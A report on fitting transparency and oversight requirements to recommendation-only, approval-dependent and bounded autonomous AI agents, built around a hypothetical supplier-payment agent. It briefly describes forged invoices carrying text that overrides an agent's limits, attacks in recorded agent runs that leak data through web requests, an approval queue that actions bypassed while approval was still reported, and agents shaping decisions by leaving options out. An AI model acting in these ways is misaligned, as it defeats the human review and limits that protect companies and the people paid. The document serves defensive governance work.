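# Matching transparency requirements to the autonomy of AI agents: recommendation-only, approval-dependent and bounded autonomous systems

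## Three kinds of AI agent and four things people can ask of them

An AI agent is a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions such as searching a database, changing a record, sending a message or moving money. Organisations that use agents need transparency requirements, which set out what people must be able to find out about those actions and what they must be able to do about them. A customer may want a reason for a refusal, an auditor may want a log, and an operations team will want a way to stop the agent when it goes wrong. How much of this makes sense depends on how far the agent acts without a person, how much harm a wrong action can do, and how much time there is to judge an action before it takes effect.

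*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) drew roughly this definition of an agent from earlier ones, but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, found no widely accepted definition and noted that even leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasises language models that direct their own process and use of tools. The difference matters when drafting a requirement. A system that only gives advice does not accomplish tasks independently, so a rule that borrows OpenAI's wording might not cover it, even though a person who follows bad advice can pay the same wrong invoice.

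### One payment agent in three versions

A hypothetical company makes 400 supplier payments a day. Of these, 360 are under €5,000 and average €1,000, totalling €360,000 a day. The other 40 are larger. The company wants an agent to take over part of the work and can build it in three versions, all with the same model and access to invoices and purchase orders.

The first version reads the invoices each morning and lists which ones to pay. A clerk reviews the list, decides what to pay, and enters the payments at the bank, which the agent cannot access. This is a recommendation-only agent, which proposes actions for a person to decide on and carry out.

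Version two prepares each payment, including the payee, account number and amount, and sends it only after the clerk approves it. This makes it an approval-dependent agent, which can carry out a consequential action only after a person approves that specific action. The finance director's general consent from January does not count, nor does approval of the morning's plan. The agent may still open all 400 invoices without asking anyone, because reading invoices and preparing payments does not move money.

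Version three pays known suppliers without asking, up to €5,000 each and €400,000 a day, and leaves everything else to a person. It is a bounded autonomous agent, meaning it acts without case-by-case approval inside limits that software enforces. These operating limits cover the permitted actions, amounts, recipients, data and times. Software needs to enforce them because the model may misread a written instruction such as "never pay more than €5,000", or a forged invoice may contain text that overrides it. A payment service that rejects any transfer above €5,000 works regardless of how the model reads its instructions. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for working out what an organisation needs before it deploys an agent, recommends this kind of independent enforcement for consequential prohibitions wherever feasible.

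If all 360 smaller payments go to known suppliers, payments on an ordinary day total €40,000 less than the daily limit. The limit also caps the amount that could be wrongly paid in one day, since 80 wrong payments of €5,000 would exhaust it.

None of the three payment agents is more intelligent than the others. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, a decision they treat as separate from what the agent is capable of. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for direction has low autonomy and high agency. Tests of the model alone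 therefore cannot show whether any of the three payment agents is fit for use. Cuneo and colleagues make the same point about read-only assistants and agents with permission to change records.

One product can also belong to two kinds at once. The company could let version three pay the small invoices and have it prepare the 40 large ones for approval. Version three would then be bounded autonomous for the small invoices and approval-dependent for the large ones. Cuneo and colleagues therefore classify each action separately. The classification also has to reflect what the agent does in practice, since it may act more independently than its settings suggest.

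### Explanation, traceability, authority and interruption

An explanation is information that lets a person judge why an agent proposes or took an action. With the recommendation-only and approval-dependent versions, the clerk needs it before the payment. A useful explanation might be that the invoice matches an open order and the warehouse confirmed delivery, but the supplier's bank account changed last week. With the bounded autonomous version, nobody reads an explanation before a small payment goes out, but people still read them later, such as a manager who reviews last week's payments or a supplier who wants to know why the agent held an invoice back.

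Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what an agent saw, did and changed. Auditors, investigators and engineers rely on it, but the software has to write the records while the agent works because nobody can recreate them later. Traceability is different from explanation. An agent can give a fluent reason for a payment even when no one can establish which copy of the invoice it had read, and a clerk given a complete log of several thousand lines can still have no idea whether to approve. Cuneo and colleagues add that an agent's own account of an action is weaker evidence than the record of the system that executed it. In their fictional banking example, a trace that reads "payment sent" supports no conclusion until someone has matched it to the bank's result. If the connection times out just as a payment goes through, the payment may look to the agent as if it failed, and trying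 again would send it twice.

An authority record shows who allowed an agent to do what, within which limits and until when. Software checks it before a payment to decide whether to permit it, and an auditor checks it afterwards to establish whether the company had agreed to such payments. For version three, it might be an entry by the finance director that names the known suppliers, both amounts and an expiry date. The recommendation-only version needs less, mainly a statement of which data it may read, because the clerk makes the payments on their own authority. A password or access key cannot replace an authority record. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether an agent has legitimate access to a system from whether anyone can currently justify letting it use that access. The paper's example is a trading agent evaluated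 in calm markets. When the market breaks down, the agent and its credentials are unchanged, but the evidence that supported its freedom to trade no longer applies.

Interruption capability is the tested ability to pause, stop or undo an agent's actions before the harm exceeds a set amount. Operators use it mostly during a run, and sometimes just after an action, to recall a payment. It is a power rather than information, but it belongs with the other requirements because people can only use it if they learn of the trouble in time. A clerk interrupts the recommendation-only agent by not paying. With the approval-dependent agent, refusing approval stops any action still waiting. The bounded autonomous agent needs its own stop control, which someone must have tested in practice and which must take effect before losses exceed the set amount. If the company sets that amount at €20,000, four wrong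 payments at the upper limit would use it up, perhaps within seconds.

### What proportionality means

A requirement is proportionate if it serves a stated purpose and is no more burdensome than that purpose needs. Whoever writes it therefore has to say what it is for and check whether a lighter requirement would do.

Suppose the company chooses the approval-dependent version and the clerk spends one minute on each payment. Approvals then take six hours and 40 minutes a day, including six hours on small payments. If the purpose is to prevent single large losses, the clerk needs to approve only the 40 large payments, which takes 40 minutes. But the small payments still add up to €360,000 a day, and an error repeated across them could be costly. Dropping approval for them is defensible only if other requirements replace it, namely enforced limits, a log that shows repeated errors, and a way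 to stop the agent before the loss grows.

The most visible effect of asking too much is delay. Each further layer of control adds waiting time, expense and new ways to fail, and Cuneo and colleagues want teams to justify every layer against the aim of the service. A clerk who sees hundreds of approval prompts a day may also stop reading them, which would leave the company with the whole burden of approval and little of the protection. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of agents that seek sign-off.

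Logs also collect private data. If the payment agent reads a shared mailbox and the company stores everything it reads "for audit", the archive will soon hold employees' sick notes and private addresses alongside the invoices. To settle a payment dispute, an auditor needs the invoice, the order, any approval and the bank's result. Cuneo and colleagues ask for data collection in proportion to its purpose, with access controls and retention periods. They do not require the model's hidden reasoning or the indiscriminate storage of sensitive data. Some purposes require fuller records. In their banking example, a team may sample conversations to monitor quality but must keep the payment records.

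Requiring too little transparency causes problems that tend to surface only after something has gone wrong. A clerk might approve a transfer to a fraudster because nothing on the screen mentioned the new account number. Or a company might find a duplicate payment and be unable to tell whether the agent, the bank or an employee caused it, while the agent keeps paying because nobody on duty knows how to stop it. Sometimes the right solution is to give the agent less independence, as Cuneo and colleagues state. Their method rests on reasoning and a fictional case, and they acknowledge that it has not yet been validated empirically.

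### Where the scales came from, and why their labels mislead

Engineers graded the independence of machines long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms with a computer doing part of the work. Its ten levels run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything, and are defined partly by what the computer must tell the person. At the fifth level, the computer acts if the person approves. At the sixth, the person has time to stop the action before it begins. From the seventh level on, the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in whether it must always report what it did, reports only when the person asks, or reports only when the computer itself selects something to report.

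In 1978, a single scale thus covered approval, interruption and reporting after the fact. It left out the reason for an action and the name of whoever had permitted it, presumably because the operator sat at the controls and supplied both.

A single scale of automation cannot show that a machine is highly automated in one part of a job and hardly at all in another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed judging a design first by its effect on human performance, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. In this model, the three payment agents are alike in how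 they gather and analyse information but differ in who makes the final choice and who carries it out.

Most current scales for AI agents return to a single dimension. Feng and colleagues name five levels after the user's role, from operator (L1) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (L5). Cuneo and colleagues number their levels 0 to 4 according to what an organisation has authorised. Shajari uses A0 to A4 for trading agents and states that the levels are specific to that setting.

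| Kind of agent | Feng and colleagues | Cuneo and colleagues | Shajari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation-only | Closest to L1 (operator), although an L1 agent may carry out a step that the user approves | Level 1, Recommend | A1 |
| Approval-dependent | No single level: L1 if the agent acts only on approved suggestions, L4 (approver) only if every consequential action needs sign-off | Level 2, Act with Approval | A2 |
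| Bounded autonomous | Often L4; L5 (observer) if the user has only activity logs and an off-switch. Neither level requires enforced limits | Level 3, Bounded Autonomous; Level 4 for broader mandates | A3; A4 adds delegation to subordinate agents |

Two of the scales start at zero, and their lowest levels fall outside all three kinds of agent. An agent at level 0 may retrieve and summarise but has no mandate to recommend, and an agent at A0 only observes.

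The most likely mistake is to equate the "approver" level (L4) of Feng and colleagues with the approval-dependent agent, which must always get approval for each consequential action. An agent at the approver level contacts its user only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs sign-off. In their example, the user can specify beforehand which actions need sign-off. A payment agent would therefore behave like version two if its user had listed every payment, but would pay without asking if the user had listed only login screens, and it would be labelled L4 in both cases. Feng and colleagues also doubt whether an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

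Later work makes the label even less reliable. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the same five levels for regulated settings and keeps the code and name of L4, but its L4 agent is approval-dependent because it pauses for explicit approval before consequential actions. In the paper's example, an agent prepares a complete case file and waits for sign-off before writing to the official record.

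The same letter code can also mean different things. In *ARYA* (2026), which describes an AI system with six levels of autonomy, A3 means that the system acts after a person approves, whereas Shajari's A3 agent executes by itself within limits. A buyer who asked for "no more than A3" could receive either. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, uses A3 for "conditional autonomy", on a scale that begins with remote control by a person. Numbered levels vary too. Level 2 in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) is a system that recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and logs every recommendation, while level 2 for Cuneo and colleagues is an agent that acts once someone approves. A contract or policy that cites a level should name the scale and describe the behaviour, for instance that the agent sends no payment until a named employee has approved it.

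## Deciding which kind of agent is in use

As the three payment agents show, the kind of agent depends on how a company sets up the software. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that proposes a standard record of what a financial firm's agent may do, therefore classifies the deployment rather than the product. A deployment is a particular model version together with its tools, credentials, settings, operating environment and named owner. A vendor's certificate can count as evidence about a deployment but cannot settle its classification.

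### From a list of actions to a classification

The first step is to list every action the deployment can take. The list should be based on the agent's tools and credentials, because a project description covers only what people intended. If the payment company gave its agent a general-purpose bank credential, the agent may be able to add new payees, and that belongs on the list even if it has never done so. Some firms with old, tangled systems may be unable to produce such a list. Hsu and colleagues want those firms' deployments to receive close scrutiny, whatever level of autonomy the firms claim.

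Agents that pass work to one another need a joint list of what they can do. One agent may fetch the data, another build the transaction and a third submit it, so together they move money although none could do it alone.

The next step is to classify each consequential action by asking who decides on it and who carries it out. Reading and drafting stay on the list because they can expose data, but they do not determine the kind of agent. (Hsu and colleagues also sort actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo.) The last step is to compare the settings with the logs. For the payment company, a month of 22 working days might look like this:

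| Consequential action | What the settings allow | What the logs show | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier up to €5,000 | The agent pays alone | 7,920 payments, none above the limit | Bounded autonomous |
| Pay more than €5,000 | The agent pays once the clerk approves | 880 approvals, typically after three seconds, with no edits or rejections | Approval-dependent on paper, autonomous in practice |
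| Correct a supplier's bank details | The agent proposes a correction and the clerk makes it | 30 proposals, of which the clerk changed or rejected 11 | Recommendation-only |
| Add a new payee | Nobody considered it, but the credential permits it | No attempts | None, until someone removes the permission or sets limits |

Two of the four rows would have been different if the company had relied on its project description. The company can easily remove the new-payee permission, but the large payments are harder to fix because the settings are correct and the clerk does press the button.

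Settings can also indicate that an action needs approval when it can run without it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a monograph on operating AI systems that write software, describes an approval queue that its author built to hold actions reserved for people. An audit found scripts that kept running when a required component was missing, and commands that ran without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could report that approval existed even when an action had bypassed the person.

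### Five tiers, defined partly by who takes over

Hsu and colleagues grade autonomy in five tiers, adapted from scales for driving automation and aviation. Unlike the scales in the previous section, theirs also specifies who or what takes over at each tier when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over | Closest kind of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person performs the task | No one needs to, because the person is already doing the work | Recommendation-only |
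| T1 | Helps with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, continuously | Recommendation-only, if the person also carries out the action |
| T2 | Works through a task of several steps, but needs approval for every material action | The person, continuously | Approval-dependent |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or a defined hazard arises | The person, after a handoff | Bounded autonomous |
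| T4 | Acts within limits without approval at the time, while software blocks everything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state; a person learns of it afterwards | Bounded autonomous |

A loan agent at T2 might gather credit and income data and fill in an application, but pause before each change to the bank's systems. An agent at T3 that screens trades for misconduct closes low-scoring alerts itself and passes on any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. A card-fraud system at T4 approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds under preset rules, too quickly for a person to step in.

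The last two tiers separate bounded autonomous agents that depend on someone being available from those that don't. Suppose that at two in the morning the payment agent finds an invoice that does not match its order. If it has to wait for a clerk to sort out the mismatch, it is at T3, and the company needs a clerk who will respond in time and understand the case. If it puts the payment on hold, records why and safely continues with other payments, it is at T4. A higher tier means less human involvement but not necessarily more risk. Hsu and colleagues argue that a well-built T4 deployment may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human backup is unreliable.

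They add a status, U, for deployments whose limits, fallback or permitted actions nobody has specified. When a deployment has this status, the firm must specify what is missing, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk.

### When approval exists only on paper

Hsu and colleagues propose assigning a deployment's tier by its effective autonomy, which is how independently the agent acts in practice, rather than its nominal autonomy, which is the level given in the settings and policy documents. A deployment qualifies as T2 only if the approval log shows substantive review. If people consistently approve by reflex, it counts as T3, however the software is configured.

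The main signs are how long reviewers take, how often they edit a proposal and how often they reject one. It also matters whether the screen names the resource the action will affect, since a clerk who sees only "approve payment run" has little to review. The payment company's clerk approves the day's 40 large payments in two minutes, though the company had planned for 40 minutes. The clerk has also made no edits or rejections in a month, so the log supports a move to T3.

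That move should worry the finance director more than the label suggests. Only the small payments have software limits, because the company was relying on the clerk to review the large ones. Without a real review, the agent makes the large payments autonomously and with no upper limit, which is closer to U than to T3. The company can either restore the review or accept that the agent acts alone and build the limits this requires.

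None of the signs is conclusive. If one large payment in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer would reject about one a month, so a month with no rejections would not be unusual. An experienced clerk may need only three seconds to recognise a monthly rent payment, and Jarmak warns that speed is not necessarily negligence and that familiarity may reflect expertise. Edits are the most informative of the three, because a reviewer who corrects a proposal has read at least part of it, but frequent corrections also mean that the agent is not ready to act alone. A seeded-error test, which sends the reviewer harmless but wrong proposals, measures attention more directly.

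Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established in the field which measured values should move a deployment from one tier to another. They also want labour protections and safeguards against using the measurements to punish workers. If a company disciplines clerks for approving too fast, the clerks may learn to wait before they click.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision in law

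An agent that cannot act can still effectively make the decision if the person acting on its advice adds no judgment of their own. Data-protection law in the EU, the UK and California addresses this for decisions that seriously affect individuals. Most supplier payments fall outside these rules, but hiring or loan recommendations may well fall within them.

The leading European case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023, C-634/21), concerns a credit score. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and for the erasure of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

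Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, pointed out that the dispute was over whether a credit score could be a "decision", not over whether the score was produced automatically or whether a credit refusal was serious.

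The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* points out that the judges relied on the fact that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, treating the score as a mere preparatory act would have risked circumventing Article 22 and left a gap in legal protection.

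The German court that referred the case had explained how that gap would arise. If only the lender decided, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the additional information that the law requires for automated decisions. The lender could not provide that information either, because it did not have it. The same can happen whenever one company buys recommendations from another, leaving the company that owes the customer an explanation with only the result.

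Under the SCHUFA ruling, not every score counts as a decision, and the court set no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. A lender that follows 98 of 100 recommended refusals would be close to the facts of that case. If it instead overturned 30 of the 100 after looking at other evidence, it would have a much better argument that its staff make the decisions.

California's test focuses on the human reviewer. The state's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, as its privacy regulator, the CPPA, confirmed in its replies to public comments (*FSOR Appendix B*). According to the law firm Kegler Brown, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output and use it to decide, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing,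 the law treats the decision as made without human involvement.

An earlier CPPA draft would have covered any output that was a "key factor" in a person's decision, even if that person had thought about it carefully. The final wording is narrower and can lead to a different result from the European case. A loan officer who understands the score, studies the file and is free to disagree could satisfy the Californian test while agreeing with the score nearly every time. In the EU, that near-total agreement would be evidence that the score determines the outcome.

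The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) made the regulations effective on 1 January 2026, but the duties for automated decisions start later. Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) describes these as decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Businesses already using such a system must comply by that date, and those that introduce one afterwards must comply before first using it.

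The UK has kept a test of human involvement but changed its legal consequences. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". For significant decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

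The meaning of "meaningful" is less settled. The Act lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count. The parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), add one criterion for people who reconsider a decision, which is how far their conclusion rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The UK's data-protection regulator opened a consultation on new guidance in March 2026. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) offers a practical standard that human review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and more than a token gesture.

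An approval log that records times, edits and rejections is useful evidence under all three regimes, but it cannot show whether the reviewer understood the score or had the authority to reject it. Training records and job descriptions therefore matter too.

### Power over the options

Even a careful reviewer can judge only what the agent presents. If the payment agent leaves an invoice off the morning's list, the clerk can't review it, and the supplier goes unpaid even though nobody decided to withhold payment.

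de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this selection power. An agent has it if it can influence the result by generating the options, choosing which of them a person sees and framing the reasons for each. In their notation, Y is the set of all permissible options and S is the part of Y that the agent presents. Every option in S may comply with every rule, and the results can still drift from what the organisation wants because the agent keeps leaving out a certain type of option. Suppose twelve qualified firms bid for a contract and the agent shortlists three. The buyer compares the three for an hour and chooses freely among them. The log would show every sign of substantive review, and the agent would still have eliminated nine bidders.

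The two researchers at the bank Santander therefore describe autonomy with separate values for reasoning, selection and action, similar to how Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions. A recommendation-only agent has no autonomy in action but can have a great deal in selection.

One objection is that filtering is often the whole reason for using an agent, and that search engines and junior staff do it too. A buyer who had to read all twelve bids in full would gain little from the software. The evidence is also limited. The researchers tested their own control system in financial scenarios under deliberate attack, and did not measure how often agents steer their users in ordinary use. They limit their claim to many, but not all, regulated settings with irreversible actions. Still, the argument justifies a small precaution. The list of actions should include "selects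 the options that a person sees", and someone should regularly check a sample of what the agent left out.

### Earning more autonomy

A company that wants to give an agent more independence needs evidence about the specific action the agent would take. Jarmak recommends widening authority by one step and for one class of action at a time, since hundreds of error-free service restarts do not show that the same system can safely replace credentials. Similarly, correct payments to known suppliers do not show that the agent can handle a change of bank details.

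For each proposal, the record should contain the action, the level of autonomy in force, the reviewer's decision, any changes and the outcome. It should include rejected and expired proposals, because a record of executed actions alone makes the agent look better than it is. It should also count changes separately from approvals. In one of Jarmak's examples, a reviewer approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the same errors if it ran alone.

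The software company GitLab advises setting the required success rate, and the number of cases used to measure it, before an agent is given more autonomy. Jarmak found one practitioner's article that proposes a threshold of roughly 95% of proposals approved without changes, but gives no measurements to support it. At 360 payments a day, that threshold would allow 18 proposals a day that a clerk would have changed or refused. Any threshold is less reliable when the sample is small. Nine successes in 10 and 90 in 100 both give a 90% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for the smaller sample and 83% to 94% for the larger one.

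GitLab and Jarmak disagree about what should happen by default once an agent has met its target. GitLab wants reviewers to ask regularly why the agent's autonomy has not widened. Jarmak always requires approval for irreversible actions with far-reaching effects, however many routine tasks the agent has completed successfully. For other actions, a named person needs to sign the decision on whether to widen autonomy and be accountable for it. Otherwise an agent can gain independence simply because a busy team stops checking its work.

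### What 300 correct payments prove

Suppose the payment agent has handled 300 independent cases without an error. Its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%, which is the 95% upper bound. If each case goes wrong with probability p, the chance of 300 correct cases in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p ≈ 0.01. At any higher error rate, 300 correct cases in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

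For any reasonably large number n of cases without an error, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual rate may be far lower. But at 360 payments a day, a 1% error rate would mean 3.6 wrong payments a day, totalling €18,000 if each were at the €5,000 limit. One error among the 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, or almost six wrong payments a day.

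The company can also use the formula to work out how long a trial has to be. If the agent makes no errors in a month, the upper bound for the next month at the same volume is three errors, whether the agent makes 100 payments or 100,000. To lower the bound to one error a month, the company needs three months without errors.

Rare but severe errors are much harder to rule out. To show that fewer than one large payment in 10,000 goes wrong, the company would need 30,000 correct ones. At 40 a day, that would take 750 working days, or almost three years, and the company would probably replace the model long before then. Jarmak concludes that for some actions, the local record can never justify wider autonomy, even if no errors have been observed.

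All of this assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones, but payments often meet neither condition. Three hundred invoices from twelve suppliers who use the same templates every month may contain little more information than twelve invoices. A trial in March does not test the agent during the year-end rush. The company may have started the agent on easy invoices, and fraudsters may adapt once they learn that clerks no longer check small payments. Shajari's trading agent, tested in calm markets and then caught in a market breakdown, illustrates the same problem.

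A trial with no recorded errors may also contain some that nobody has found yet. If the agent pays a fraudster instead of a supplier, the company may not know until the supplier asks for its money weeks later. If a clerk corrected the agent's proposals during the trial, the results reflect the clerk's work as well as the agent's. An owner can reduce these problems by counting unusual cases separately, deliberately testing difficult invoices and waiting for late complaints before calculating the bound.

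### Losing autonomy

A classification should expire even if nothing has gone wrong. In the worked examples by Hsu and colleagues, it lasts for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. Changes that can void it include a new model version, a new tool, a broader credential, a weaker control, use in a new domain, a change of owner, or a new route by which agents delegate work to one another. Some changes may need only a partial retest, but which ones is an open research question in the draft. Until that is resolved, it is safer to treat a change as material unless someone can explain why it cannot affect the agent's behaviour.

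In their example of a payment-exceptions agent at a bank, a new model from the vendor suspends the agent's record until someone retests the agent. The company in the running example could likewise require approval for small payments again, but a clerk would then need six hours a day to approve them. If the company has given the clerk other work, it could not demote the agent in practice and would have to choose between stopping payments and letting an unclassified agent continue.

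Many companies may face this choice. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecast in May 2026 that 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they identify only after incidents in production. The press release gives no method, sample or margin of error, and Gartner sells advice on managing such agents.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the firm's earlier survey of 360 IT application leaders. In mid-2025, Gartner (2025) found that only 15% of them were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which it defined as tools that need no human oversight. For 40% of all enterprises to demote an autonomous agent, at least 40% must have one. Adoption may have grown quickly, or the forecast may use a broader definition, since Gartner's 2026 description of autonomous agents includes human review of exceptions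 and logs. Not every demotion would be a failure, since a company that returns an agent to approval when its classification expires is acting before an incident exposes the gap.

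## Rating the consequences of an action and the time available

The list of actions shows what an agent can do and who decides on each action. Before setting requirements, a company also has to rate each action's consequence (how much harm it could do if it is wrong) and its decision window (how long anyone has to judge it before acting or refusing no longer helps). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people step in at points that reflect the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since they cannot approve every step of a long task.

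### What to record for each action

To rate an action's consequences, the company records how much one wrong action could cost, how many could happen before anyone notices, how many people they would affect, whether they have a legal effect, and how hard they are to undo. The most serious of these should determine the rating, because an average could hide it. When a lender wrongly refuses a mortgage, it may lose very little, but the applicant loses a home.

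The rating should also cover harm that an action makes possible later. Changing a supplier's bank details moves no money, but if the new account number is wrong, every later payment to that supplier will be misdirected.

Hsu and colleagues propose twelve classes of action, which are a useful starting point. They range from actions without side effects to actions that extend what the agent can do. The examples here come from the payment company.

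| Class | Example | How hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Open an invoice | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyse or compute | Match an invoice to an order | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Write an email for the clerk to send | Fully reversible |
| A4 Recommend or route | List the invoices to pay | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Add a note to a supplier's record | Reversible |
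| A6 Submit or commit internally | Close a disputed case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Email a supplier | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Put a payment on hold | Partially reversible |
| A9 Move funds | Send a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a tax return | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Change who may approve payments | Irreversible, and amplifies risk |
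| A12 Delegate or create agents | Give another agent a bank credential | Amplifies risk |

An action's class alone does not determine its rating. A €3 payment falls in A9, two classes above an email that sends the whole customer list to the wrong address. The bank-details correction would probably count as A5, and a clerk can indeed change the number back, but cannot undo payments already sent.

Hsu and colleagues add six modifiers. Data authority is the sensitivity of the data an agent may access, and the reversibility profile is whether its actions can be undone without a heavy penalty. Customer and market impact is the effect on others, and population scope is the range of people affected. The last two modifiers affect how far the rating can be trusted. Stack composability is whether the agent's tools are fixed in advance or assembled while it runs. If they are assembled while it runs,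 the agent may take actions nobody has rated. Accountability is who is responsible for the model, the surrounding software and the infrastructure.

### Is a read-only agent safer than one that drafts payments?

Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous read-only agent carries less risk than a copilot that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. There is a good case for this, since reading an invoice does not change the bank balance, and a clerk who approves transfers in three seconds offers little protection against a wrong one.

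However, the comparison leaves out data leaks, which Hsu and colleagues exclude from the twelve classes in a footnote. They acknowledge that access to sensitive data can make a read-only agent much riskier. If such an agent can open web pages, it can leak what it has read, because the requests it sends to outside servers can contain that data.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested approval rules on 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 29 of them, an attack had succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular action. A rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have required approval in 18 of these. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have required approval in all 29, and would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,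 and the test could not show whether a person would have refused the requests.

Reading data is less risky than drafting a €5,000 transfer if the data is harmless or the agent has no way to send anything out. But if the agent can read thousands of medical files and open any web page, the drafted transfer is the smaller risk.

### Undoing an action and repairing the harm

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A payment that has been sent, for example, does not meet the second and third requirements.

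Their scale has five classes:

- **R0:** no effect, so the agent may act alone.
- **R1:** restorable, so the agent may act and then notify someone.
- **R2:** compensable at a known and limited cost, so the agent must ask or stay within a pre-approved budget.
- **R3:** hard to recover, so the agent must ask each time.
- **R4:** irreversible, so the agent must never act on its own authority.

The same kind of payment can belong in different classes depending on who receives it. If a known supplier is paid €1,000 twice, it will probably deduct the extra €1,000 from its next invoice, which makes the mistake compensable. A fraudster will not give the money back, which is one reason to limit the payment agent to known suppliers.

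An undo command can cause damage even when it works. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else change another paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the test, this removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. Merging the versions kept the later change, but when both edits affected the same line, the software had to leave the conflict unresolved. A company that restores yesterday's supplier list to remove an agent's mistake could likewise lose a correction that a clerk made this morning.

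Ratings of reversibility also tend to depend on who makes them. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of their draft labels with help from an AI system, the researcher agreed with 75 and moved 67 of the other 73 to a class for actions that are harder to undo. The review was not independent, but it suggests that a second person should check any label that lets an agent act alone.

Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer at the IT company Wipro, points out in an opinion piece that reversing an action does not necessarily repair the harm. If the agent wrongly holds a supplier's payment for a week, the clerk can release it with one click, but by then the supplier may have missed its payroll. The rating should therefore include the harm that remains after a successful reversal and who would compensate for it. Vendors' documents may not help much with this. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*,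 Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found recovery clearly described in only two, though some systems may have unpublished controls.

### Small actions add up

A limit on each action does not limit the total. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but the $270 total breaks the daily limit, which a check on individual purchases cannot detect.

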